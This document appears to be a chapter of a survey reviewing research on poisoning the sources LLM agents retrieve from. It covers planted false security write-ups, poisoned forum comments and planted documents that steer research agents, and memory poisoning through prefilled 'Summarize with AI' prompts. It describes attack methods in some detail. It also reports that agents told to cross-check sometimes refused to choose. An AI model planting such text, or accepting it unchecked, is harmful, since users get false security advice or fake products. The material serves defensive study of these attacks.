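People who collect thousands of write-ups can hardly check each claim. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) used write-ups scraped from CTFtime, a site that lists competitions, and its quality criteria included a minimum of 30 lines. That removes thin write-ups, but a false one can easily be long enough to pass. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) was stricter and kept only write-ups with a verifiable flag. A correct flag is evidence that somebody solved the challenge, but the write-up can still contain false statements.

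### Eleven puzzles and eleven real vulnerabilities

Park and colleagues built a store of 8,651 security write-ups. Their retriever ran a keyword search and a vector search and merged the two rankings. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated selected tests on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

The eleven puzzles came from Dreamhack, a site whose puzzles are discussed mostly in Korean, so few English texts would contradict the poisoned write-ups. Three of the eleven real vulnerabilities were well documented, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in the logging library Log4j. The other eight had 2025 CVE numbers, and the team classed them as too recent for Opus 4.6 to have learned about in training.

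The imagined attacker can publish text on public sites but has no access to the model, the retriever or the agent's session. Each planted write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to write and centred on one false claim, usually about software outside the code the agent could see. The write-ups imitated a solver's own account, often with invented measurements. Many named the correct approach and then explained why it supposedly fails, much as CorruptRAG's texts mention the right answer and call it outdated. The team noticed in pilot rounds that these features worked well, but didn't compare write-ups that had them with plainer ones.

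The agents received the poison in one of two ways:

- In the handover test, which the paper calls oracle retrieval, the team put the poisoned write-up straight into the prompt along with the puzzle's files. This measures only whether the model believes the text.
- In the end-to-end test, the team added the write-up to a private copy of the store. The agent had to find it by searching, and it had tools for solving the puzzle.

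The team withheld any correct write-ups in the store that would have competed with the poisoned ones, so the agent had no other source on the disputed point.

Park and colleagues counted a poisoned text as adopted if the agent's strategy depended on a claim found only in that text. This is a better measure than searching the answer for certain words, as PoisonedRAG's scoring program did. But deciding what a strategy depends on takes judgement, and Park and colleagues don't report who made that judgement or how many times they ran each test.

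### The Verification Boundary

The agents rejected some planted claims and adopted others. Park and colleagues explain the difference by what the agent could use to refute the claim. They call this the Verification Boundary and divide claims into three levels. For a claim c,

```
L(c; S, K) = Level 1  if S settles c
             Level 2  if S does not settle c, but K is enough to judge it
             Level 3  otherwise
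```

S is the material in front of the agent, such as source code and configuration files. K is the model's own knowledge. The formula describes what the agent can check, so both true and false claims have a level. The examples in this table are invented.

| Level | Claim in a write-up | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, code-verifiable | The login form removes quotation marks. | The form's code, which the agent has |
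| 2, knowledge-verifiable | A popular database ignores all but the first line of a query. | General knowledge of that database |
| 3, runtime-dependent | This release of an obscure image library rejects any file that another program has open. | A test on the running library |

According to Park and colleagues, agents almost never adopt false claims at Level 1 and almost always adopt them at Level 3. At Level 2, the result depends on the model. A newer model knows more, so some claims that were at Level 3 for its predecessor move to Level 2. But a model can't learn from training how a particular server is set up.

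The formula treats K as independent of the poison, but it may not be. *Cyber-Zero* used 6,188 public write-ups to produce training data for security agents. If false write-ups got through the filtering for such data, a model might learn the same false claim that it later retrieves.

### What the agents adopted

In the handover tests on the eleven puzzles, both Claude generations rejected some poisons and adopted others, and only Opus 4 adopted the rest. In the nine-puzzle comparison between model families, GPT-5.3 and Gemini adopted every poison. The paper reports that Claude adopted five out of five, with unexplained dashes for the other four puzzles. If the dashes stand for rejections, Claude adopted five out of nine.

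The poison misled the agent in three ways across these nine puzzles. In four, the agent dismissed a real flaw as unusable. In three, it turned to a different attack that couldn't work. In the other two, it recognised the right type of flaw but followed faulty steps to exploit it. This last kind of error could be especially hard for a reviewer to notice because the diagnosis is correct.

For the real vulnerabilities, the planted texts mostly described a protection that would supposedly stop the attack. Opus 4.6 responded as follows:

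| Vulnerabilities | Poisons adopted |
|---|---|
| Well-documented: Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0 of 3 |
| Recent: React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | 7 of 7 |
| Recent: Redis | 0 of 1 |

The Redis flaw involves Lua scripts that run inside the database. A crafted script can interfere with the garbage collector, which frees unused memory, and possibly run the attacker's code on the server. The poisoned write-up contained the false claim that a guard in the garbage collector prevents this. An earlier model generation accepted the claim, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific facts about how Redis confines Lua scripts.

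Opus 4.6 probably hadn't read about this flaw in training, because Lakhani (2025), in *Security Advisory*, announced it for Redis on 3 October 2025, after both training dates Anthropic gives for the model. General knowledge of Redis, a widely used database, seems to have been enough. This is the best single piece of evidence for Level 2, because the claim stayed the same while the model changed.

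### Levels assigned after the results

The perfect score at Level 3 is partly circular because Park and colleagues used the observed pattern of adoption, along with the kind of evidence available, to assign levels to the real vulnerabilities. The Redis claim, like the seven claims that Opus 4.6 adopted, was about the inner workings of running software. If the model had adopted it too, the team would presumably have put it at Level 3.

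Without the labels, the finding is that Opus 4.6 adopted seven of eight false claims about recent vulnerabilities and none of three about old ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the seven adoptions were distributed at random among the eleven vulnerabilities, all seven would involve recent ones only 2.4% of the time (8/330). The adoption rate for recent vulnerabilities is much less certain, since seven out of eight is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%.

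The comparison also can't separate the type of claim from the age of the vulnerability. All eight poisoned write-ups for recent vulnerabilities made claims about runtime behaviour, and the agent couldn't have refuted any of them from the code it had. Adding a claim that the code contradicts for each recent vulnerability would show whether the agent accepts almost anything about an unfamiliar flaw or only what it can't check.

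Some of the seven claims might not be at Level 3 for an agent with access to more files. Park and colleagues chose claims that can't be checked against the CVE description alone, but React, n8n, OpenSSL and Tika all publish their source code. An agent could search the code of Next.js, a web framework built on React, for the safeguard that the React poison described. The OpenSSL poison is harder to check this way because it concerned stack canaries, values that a program checks to detect damaged memory, which depend on how each copy of the software was compiled.

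A fairer test would set the levels in advance. People who hadn't seen the results could classify each claim from the agent's files, and the researchers could ask each model about the software before it read any poisoned write-ups. The researchers could then count how often the predicted level matched what the agent did.

### Which vulnerabilities were too recent

Anthropic gives two end dates for Opus 4.6's training data. The model's system card describes public web data up to May 2025, along with private data and data from users. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025. Both dates can be right if the private or user data ran later than the web data.

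The difference matters for SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within a company. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) first appeared on 19 July 2025, between the two dates. Opus 4.6 may therefore have learned something about the flaw and still adopted the poisoned content. The React and Redis flaws became public after both dates.

The same help page gives January 2026 for the next model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic's training data for that model could include reports on the SharePoint, Redis and React flaws, so comparing it with Opus 4.6 could test the Verification Boundary. If the Verification Boundary is right, Opus 4.7 should reject some of the claims that Opus 4.6 adopted, but adopt similar claims about flaws disclosed after January 2026.

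### One puzzle with two outcomes

The puzzle dh-47 does not fit the three levels well. Its poison made a false claim about SQLite's write-ahead log, a file where the database records changes before adding them to its main file. Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all adopted the claim in the comparison of model families, and Park and colleagues list the puzzle among their runtime-dependent cases. But in the end-to-end test, the agent found the poison, read code in the puzzle that contradicted it, and rejected the claim.

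The formula allows for this if S was different in the two tests, because a claim can move from Level 3 to Level 1 when the agent gets more code. But the handover test also supplied the puzzle's files, and the paper doesn't establish whether those files left out the relevant code or the model had it and didn't use it. If the model had the code, the level depends on where the agent looks as well as on what is available, and the agent may still accept a false claim that it could check.

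The puzzle dh-75 raises a similar doubt about the label "runtime-dependent". Its poisoned claim concerned how glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, reads internet addresses written in hexadecimal (base-16). The agent also adopted the claim in the end-to-end test. Anyone with a Linux shell and the right version of glibc could test such a claim in seconds. Park and colleagues report that none of the agents tried to check exact versions or probe running software. The label therefore covers claims these agents didn't check, which may include some they could have checked.

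The end-to-end evidence is also thin. Park and colleagues report that the planted text ranked at or near the top of the search results in successful cases, but they describe only these two puzzles and give no overall success rate. Because they withheld competing write-ups where needed, the tests don't show how often a planted text would outrank them in the full store.

### How long an information monopoly lasts

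Public evidence about a flaw can be wrong just after its disclosure, as it was for the React flaw known as React2Shell. *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, by the flaw's discoverer, Davidson (2025), dates the announcement and the patch to 3 December 2025. Supposed proofs of concept (sample code that demonstrates a flaw) soon spread, but many worked only if a developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to outsiders, which the real flaw did not require. Publications and some vulnerability databases referred to these false examples, and Davidson warned that people who tested their servers with them could wrongly conclude that the servers were safe.

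The poisoned write-ups caused the same mistake in several puzzles, but here it happened without a planned poisoning campaign. Baines (2025), in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub*, describes the first wave as almost entirely useless exploits written with AI. On 4 December, a researcher published one that worked, and Rapid7 confirmed it that afternoon (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck, the company where Baines reviews exploits, had approved 128 GitHub exploits for this flaw and blocked 127.

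For a famous flaw, therefore, only false exploits were available for about a day. An agent that searched a week later would have found plenty of genuine material, though about half of what VulnCheck reviewed was still unusable. For less famous software, genuine material may take much longer to appear. The handover test most closely resembles that first day, when an agent might find one plausible account and nothing to compare it with.

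Even on that first day, the monopoly covered only part of the subject. React and Vercel, the company behind Next.js, had released patches with the announcement, so an agent had reliable advice on whether to update, but not on whether an attacker could really use the flaw. Official advice can also arrive in stages. Microsoft published guidance on the SharePoint flaw while attackers were already exploiting it, and added the security update for SharePoint 2016 two days later.

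### Marking what the agent can't check

Verification prompting instructs the agent to distinguish claims it can check against the available files from claims that depend on runtime behaviour or lack support. Park and colleagues tried this on five puzzles where the agent had adopted the poison every time. Adoption fell to 0% in four puzzles and to about 0% in the fifth, dh-75. The agent labelled the planted claims as unverified and went back to a plan based on the source code.

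This is a large effect for a change of wording, and it suggests that the agents had been accepting claims they could have recognised as unsupported. But with only five puzzles, zero adoptions are consistent with a true adoption rate of up to about 50% on similar puzzles.

Whether an agent adopts the poison also doesn't settle whether it solves the puzzle. An agent that ignores the poison may still fail, and Park and colleagues don't report how many puzzles the agent solved. They also don't report how it treats true claims. Genuine exploits often depend on a library's odd behaviour, and a write-up that explains this behaviour would get the same "unverified" label as the poison. An agent that set aside all such claims would lose much of the benefit of write-ups. Testing the same prompt with honest write-ups would measure that loss.

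All five puzzles came with code the agent could fall back on. The team doesn't report trying the prompt on the seven recent vulnerabilities, where Opus 4.6 had little to fall back on. The prompt changes neither S nor K in the formula, so a Level 3 claim remains at Level 3. It makes the agent more cautious but doesn't establish whether the protection described in the write-up exists.

### Comparing several sources

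With multi-source retrieval, the agent compares several write-ups before choosing a plan. Park and colleagues report a substantial drop in adoption when correct write-ups were available, but give no figures. When there were no correct write-ups, the defence failed because the only other text the agent could retrieve was weak or irrelevant.

A second source therefore helps only if someone has already published the right answer. Adding correct texts to the store weakened PoisonedRAG for the same reason. Credibility scores are similarly limited, since they can't supply a correct write-up that nobody has written. An agent that searches the open web has more places to look, but an attacker can publish there too.

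Park and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to both defences, although they didn't test this. An attacker could publish several false write-ups that agree with each other, so that comparing sources seems to confirm the claim. An attacker could also disguise a runtime claim as a fact about the code, for example in an invented patch note. The agent might then mark the claim as verified, in which case the prompt would have made the false claim more convincing. An agent that read the code itself instead of the write-up's description would be harder to fool this way.

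### Running the software

The missing evidence has to come from outside the retrieved text, most directly from the software itself. If an agent builds the vulnerable version and the attack works, the claim that a protection blocks the attack is false, at least on that setup.

Agents can already reproduce many vulnerabilities. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a group of agents that download the vulnerable code, set it up, and write an exploit and a separate program to check that the exploit worked. It reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities at an average cost of $2.77 each. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) describes a similar system that reproduced 71 of 102, including some with no public proof of concept. Such a system could therefore end an information monopoly before anyone publishes a correct write-up.

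CVE-GENIE also reads advisories and proofs of concept linked from the CVE record, so a false one could mislead it at first, but its final exploit has to pass a test. A false claim that a protection exists could still lead the agents to stop too early.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. CVE-GENIE failed on 413 published vulnerabilities, and a failure can come from a wrong setting or a missing component as easily as from a real protection. An agent that had read a poisoned write-up might take its own failure as confirmation of the write-up's claim. To avoid this, the agent could treat only successful attacks as evidence and leave the claim unsettled after a failure.

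Complex products are the hardest to test. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the three best of 20 agents on 80 real vulnerabilities. The agents handled simple flaws in libraries well but consistently failed on services that need several components and a login. SharePoint and Oracle E-Business Suite also need both. Their makers don't publish the source code, so a user would have to supply it to CVE-GENIE.

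The program that judges the test can also be wrong. In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026), an agent confirms a vulnerability only after observing runtime evidence, but the same small model, gpt-5.4-nano, both looks for the flaws and verifies them. The researchers warn that the two stages can share errors. A check in ordinary code, such as one for whether a particular file appeared on the test server, would depend less on the model's judgement.

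Park and colleagues recommend that an agent look for more evidence or pass the decision to a person when its plan rests mainly on one claim it can't verify. That person may not be able to verify the claim either, but can often make the decision without doing so. In the first days of React2Shell, for example, Davidson couldn't yet share a definitive way to tell whether a server was vulnerable, and he advised anyone in doubt to install the patch.

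## Poisoned web pages and research agents

Park and colleagues' security agents searched a private collection of write-ups, but research agents usually search the open web. A research agent is a language model that runs many searches, reads the results and writes a cited report. An analyst might ask one which antivirus program to buy, or what other companies have published about a new hacking group. Strangers wrote most of the pages the agent will read, and anyone can add a sentence to some of the most popular ones.

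### From a question to a cited report

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026) surveys 34 studies and divides an agent's work into four stages. In planning, the agent splits the user's question into smaller ones and writes search queries. In retrieval, it sends the queries to a search engine and opens some of the results. In evidence integration, it takes notes, compares sources and decides which claims to accept. It can then return to planning with new questions, and may search tens or hundreds of times before the last stage, in which it writes the report.

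A RAG classifier typically searches once, using the text it has to label. A research agent writes its own queries, and the later ones depend on what it has already read:

qₜ₊₁ = P(q₀, C₁, …, Cₜ)

Here q₀ is the user's question, Cₜ is the text retrieved in round t, and P is the planner. A false text in C₁ can affect the report directly and can also change every later query.

For a research agent, web pages serve as the vector store and a search engine as the retriever. The highest-ranked pages end up in the prompt, and the agent in effect treats them as ground truth. Three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, also build a small knowledge base during each run. They save their findings there and write the report from it, so a false claim that gets in can remain there until the report is written.

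The citations in an agent's finished report only show where its claims came from, so an accurately cited claim can still be false if it came from a poisoned page.

### One sentence on a popular page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first looked at which pages agents read. They asked the three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants, dating apps, cryptocurrency and cancelling an internet contract. The agents used Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini.

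Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The same pages also kept coming up. The team measured this as recurrence:

ρ(u) = (questions on a topic for which the agent retrieves page u) / (all questions on that topic)

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. An attacker can therefore search for the topic, note which editable pages recur, and add a comment to one of them, without having to predict anyone's question. The page already ranks well, so it meets PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition.

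The researchers used a program that intercepted the search results and, whenever the chosen page came up, added about 13 words recommending a made-up product or business. They posted nothing online. The table shows the results for one poisoned page per topic.

| System | Agent retrieved the page | Report cited the page | Report named the fake | Named the fake, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
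| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

Reports named the fake only when the agent had retrieved the poisoned page, so the fourth column is the second multiplied by the last. For Co-STORM, that is 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the attacker's text, but that range comes from the last column, which covers only runs where the agent retrieved the poisoned page. Over all runs, the fake appeared in 22% to 37% of reports.

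Even these rates may be too high for a single real comment. Reddit blocks simple programs that try to fetch its pages, so the agents normally saw only the extract of about 25 words in the search results. The test added the attacker's sentence to that extract, whereas a real attacker can't choose which words the search engine displays.

A second test gave the agents whole Reddit threads. For each topic, the team added about 130 words to the end of each of three threads, where an agent was least likely to read them. The poison made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the retrieved text. Among runs that retrieved a poisoned thread, the report named the fake in 53% with Co-STORM, 41% with STORM and 30% with OmniThink. Across all runs, 18% to 31% of reports named it. The abstract describes the 30% to 53% range as a citation rate and the attack as poisoning a whole subreddit (one of Reddit's forums), but the results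 table gives the range as the share of reports that named the fake when three pages were poisoned.

PoisonedRAG needed a much larger share of the context to work reliably, but its task was harder because its planted answer had to replace the correct one. A report on restaurants can recommend a fake restaurant alongside three real ones.

### Antivirus software and other topics

In runs that retrieved the one poisoned page, the fake antivirus program appeared in 50% of Co-STORM's reports on antivirus software, 60% of STORM's and 20% of OmniThink's. These figures are rough because each topic had only 16 questions on average. A reader who installs a fake antivirus program could be installing malware.

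The attack worked less often for cryptocurrency, where the agents named the fake in 0% to 30% of exposed runs. STORM named a fake roadside-assistance service every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model accepts an unknown currency less readily than an unknown towing company.

They observed two commercial systems, OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, without attacking them. Both search from their companies' own servers, so an attack would have meant posting false text on the live web, which the team considered unethical. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini's citations pointed to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's system. OpenAI's system may read such pages without citing them, so it could still be vulnerable despite its low figure. Luo and colleagues found no study that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial research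 product.

### Blocking sites and filtering text

The simplest defence is to block the sites where anyone can write. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. This drop is tiny, although the abstract says that blocking degrades the reports. The researchers argue that the score, which comes from a language model, mostly reflects how well the agent writes and doesn't capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, and a security team would also lose early reports of new threats. The agent could also still retrieve pages from editable sites missing from the blocklist.

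A perplexity filter, which removes unusual text, would do harm because the planted text had slightly lower perplexity than genuine forum posts. The filter would discard genuine posts and keep the planted text. The team also considered having a language model screen every retrieved page, but estimated only the increase in model calls, which was 33% to 61%.

Looking for oddities in the finished report didn't help detect the poisoning either. Poisoned reports had an embedding similarity of 0.86 to 0.89 with clean reports on the same question, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 between clean reports on different questions about the same topic. Two clean runs of the same question would have been a fairer baseline, since reports on different questions would naturally differ more.

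### Planted documents that steer the next search

A poisoned comment only has to get into the agent's notes. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more ambitious attack, in which documents the agent finds early change what it looks for later.

The attack targeted GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that runs a first search before it writes its plan. For each of 25 questions, the attackers wrote five documents that build up a false story. Each document presents an argument for one claim and treats the claims in the earlier documents as established. In one story, mainstream nuclear fusion had failed and "sonofusion", fusion driven by sound waves, had taken over. An agent that finds these documents early may make sonofusion one of its sub-questions, and searching for it then brings up more planted documents. The attack uses no hidden commands and relies on the agent following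 up an unfamiliar idea, as a good researcher normally would.

To measure the damage, the team extracted 30 claims from each report and had a language model mark those that matched a planted claim. They call the resulting score PRISM:

PRISM = (total weight of matching claims) / (total weight of all claims)

A plain factual claim has a weight of 4, and a framing claim, which shapes how readers see the whole subject, has a weight of 8. If a report had one of each and only the framing claim matched, the score would be 8/12, or 67%. The researchers chose these weights themselves, but the trends were the same under five other weightings.

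They compared two ways in. In the local version, the attacker writes to the agent's own document store. In the web version, the planted documents compete with real search results for a fixed number of places. These are the averages over the 25 questions:

| Planted documents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store | 17.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 24.9% | 28.0% |
| Web results | 12.6% | 15.8% | 23.6% | 24.7% | 26.4% |

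Competition from genuine pages helped against one or two planted documents but had almost no effect against four or five, when poisoning worked about as well in the web test as in a private store. But the team added the planted documents to the candidates for every sub-question, which favored the attacker because the documents never had to rank in a real search engine. Pan and colleagues treat the web figures as an upper bound. The scores also vary between experiments. A separate web test with three planted documents gave only 13% to 16%, so small differences in the table mean little.

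### Why the plan matters more than the pages

Planting more documents could do more damage either because the agent reads more false text or because the documents distort its list of sub-questions. To separate the two effects, the researchers saved the lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then reused each list with either one or five planted documents in the web results.

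| Source of the sub-questions | One document available | Five documents available |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Runs with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Five times as much poison made no difference when the agent used sub-questions from the lightly poisoned runs, but with the other sub-questions, even one poisoned document did more damage than five had done before. Removing bad pages halfway through a run might therefore come too late, because the agent would still be researching the attacker's questions.

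The team's defence, Root Query Anchoring, repeats the user's original question in the prompt whenever the agent takes notes or writes new questions. On ten of the questions, it reduced the score from 38.5% to 18.3%, more than rewording queries (24.6%), retrieving more documents (23.9%) or filtering by perplexity (29.3%) did. It also raised a separate measure of report quality from 0.50 to 0.62. The planted documents stay in the search results, which may be why about half of the damage remains. Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could word the planted documents more like the original question. They saw similar relative reductions on two other agents, Perplexica and DeerFlow, but those results varied greatly from question to question.

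Luo and colleagues steered agents in a different way, which they call agenda seeding. Their agents compared invented products in an offline test. One planted buying guide agreed with the mainstream reviews but introduced a made-up measure of quality, and two other planted pages reported that the attacker's product did best on it. The agent searched for this measure in 72% to 88% of runs and ranked the attacker's product first in 16% to 28%, although the product was third best. When three pages simply praised the product instead, the agent ranked it first in 0% to 6% of runs.

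Query anchoring failed against agenda seeding. For the two models in the main defence test, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with or without it. Luo and colleagues' version of anchoring discards follow-up queries whose embeddings are too far from the original question. A question about a product's quality is close to the original even if it asks about a fictitious measure, so most of these queries passed. The agents also often found the pages about the measure in their first search, before there were any follow-up queries to discard. Pan and colleagues instead repeat the original question in the prompt, which might work better or fail for the same reasons.

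Telling the agents to cross-check their sources cut the attack's success rate to 8.8%. On clean pages, however, the instruction reduced how often they chose the best product from 100% to 86%, mostly because they refused to choose.

### Bare, disguised and seemingly corroborated claims

The agents in these tests had to judge how well the pages supported a claim. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment directly in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* by keeping a false claim fixed and changing how well supported it looked.

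Each claim promoted a made-up brand. At the first level, a personal or community post simply stated the claim. At the second, the claim was part of an ordinary-looking guide, ranking or review. At the third, the page added ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback, all invented. The team mixed 770 poisoned pages per level with 72,039 real ones and gave ten models the same 120 shopping questions. An agent first saw only titles and addresses, then chose which pages to open.

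The table gives the share of runs that ended with the agent recommending the fake brand, counting only runs in which it came across the brand. Even calling the brand "worth considering" counted as a recommendation. The figure after each arrow is for runs in which the prompt warned the agent about poisoned pages.

| Model | Bare | Disguised | Seemingly corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
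| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |
| Average of all ten | 43.4% → 28.6% | 48.0% → 36.2% | 51.0% → 38.8% |

These models are much newer than GPT-4o-mini, but without the warning they still recommended a nonexistent brand in nearly half of the exposed runs. False support made this more likely on average, though not for every model. Judging from the percentages, each cell has about 60 exposed runs, so a single model's figure has a margin of error of around 12 points. Kimi K3's slightly lower score on disguised claims and the small changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with the warning could easily be due to chance.

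The warning did make agents check more. They looked up the brand and opened a new, independent page in 17% of runs, up from about 2%. This rate was the same at all three levels, so less checking doesn't explain why agents accepted the corroborated claims more often. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap.

Even with the warning, about five in six runs included no independent check. This measure may be a little unfair to the agents. A brand that doesn't exist has no honest reviews, so a careful search might find nothing, which doesn't count as a check. A person would probably take the lack of results as a bad sign.

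Few agents accepted the brand and then found independent evidence, but most of those that did reversed their conclusion (17 of 23 with the warning). Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped, reducing Kimi K3's rate from 47.8% to 38.1% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 50.3% to 34.2% with the standard prompt. The warning raised token use by about a quarter and made the answers slightly less useful for all ten models.

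### How far the web resembles a security store

A research agent and a security RAG system have the same basic weakness, because both select text for its relevance and then trust it. Several attacks work on both with almost no change. Pages that seem to confirm each other exploit a research agent in the same way that authority farming could exploit AuthRank. A claim about an invented product is also on the unverifiable side of the Verification Boundary, since the agent has no file or reliable memory to check it against.

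The biggest difference between a security store and the web is that the store has an owner, who can restrict write access, compare the store with a clean copy and delete a bad entry. Nobody can do this for the whole web. A moderator can remove a comment from one forum, but the search engine may keep showing the old text until it crawls the page again. The agent's user can block whole sites or allow only approved ones, but both measures also exclude what honest strangers write.

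The web is harder for an attacker in other respects. He usually knows only the topic, whereas in PoisonedRAG he knew the exact question. The agent writes its own queries, and a commercial search engine ranks the results by rules he can't inspect. His text also has to survive moderation, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long a planted comment would last.

An early error can compound in later steps, as it did when planted documents distorted the list of sub-questions. But in Pan and colleagues' tests, more rounds of research changed the form of the falsehoods without making the reports more poisoned overall. A shallow report on solar cells described a sweeping shift away from one technology, while a deeper one gave invented test results, such as an efficiency loss of over 40% in eight months. Invented test results look more like ordinary evidence, so a reader may be less likely to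 question them.

More steps also give an agent more chances to find the truth. Bi and colleagues tested two models and found that they recommended fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly than when they were given a single batch of results. Whether extra searches help probably depends on what the agent searches for. An agent that looks for independent reviews may recover, but one that searches for a term the attacker invented will mostly find the attacker's pages.

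### False text that the assistant saves

A poisoned web page usually affects only one report. Its influence can last longer if the assistant has a memory, a set of saved notes that it adds to later prompts. The memory works as a small knowledge base that the assistant writes for itself. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or slanted text into those notes, and the assistant reuses it.

Microsoft (2026) describes a commercial version that uses "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. When a visitor clicks the button, it opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A saved instruction can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects, as Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* explains.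 MITRE lists the technique as Memory Poisoning in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

This attack starts as prompt injection, because the link contains a command. Once the assistant has saved the note, the note works like a poisoned entry in a store. Taking down the web page doesn't help then, and the user has to find and delete the note. For a security team, a saved preference for one vendor could bias every later product comparison, even after everyone has forgotten clicking the button.

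### Who is already doing this

Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* gives the observation period as 60 days. This is good evidence that businesses are trying memory poisoning, which Microsoft says free tools make very easy. But Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures don't establish how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it.

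Stan Ventures (2026), a marketing agency, reports that all 31 were legitimate companies rather than scammers or malware groups, and that one was a security vendor. An attacker could use the same kind of link to make an assistant trust a site that spreads malware, though Microsoft counted only promotional uses.

There are also signs of real attempts to poison web pages. After a draft of Zhang and colleagues' paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said people were already planting text there to influence AI answers, and changed the forum's rules. The researchers then simulated such an attack on Co-STORM with 460 questions about supplements. With one poisoned source, 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

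In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation tested poisoning on the live web. The programme invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. According to Bi and colleagues, several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices. The journalists behind this demonstration had no more access than any seller or criminal would have.

Luo and colleagues also cite a large study that found hidden commands to AI systems on real web pages, most of them invisible to human readers. None of this evidence shows how many intruders poison the research of security teams. They would be hard to count, because a planted post that calls a malicious domain harmless looks like any other mistaken post, and an agent that repeats the claim will cite it properly.
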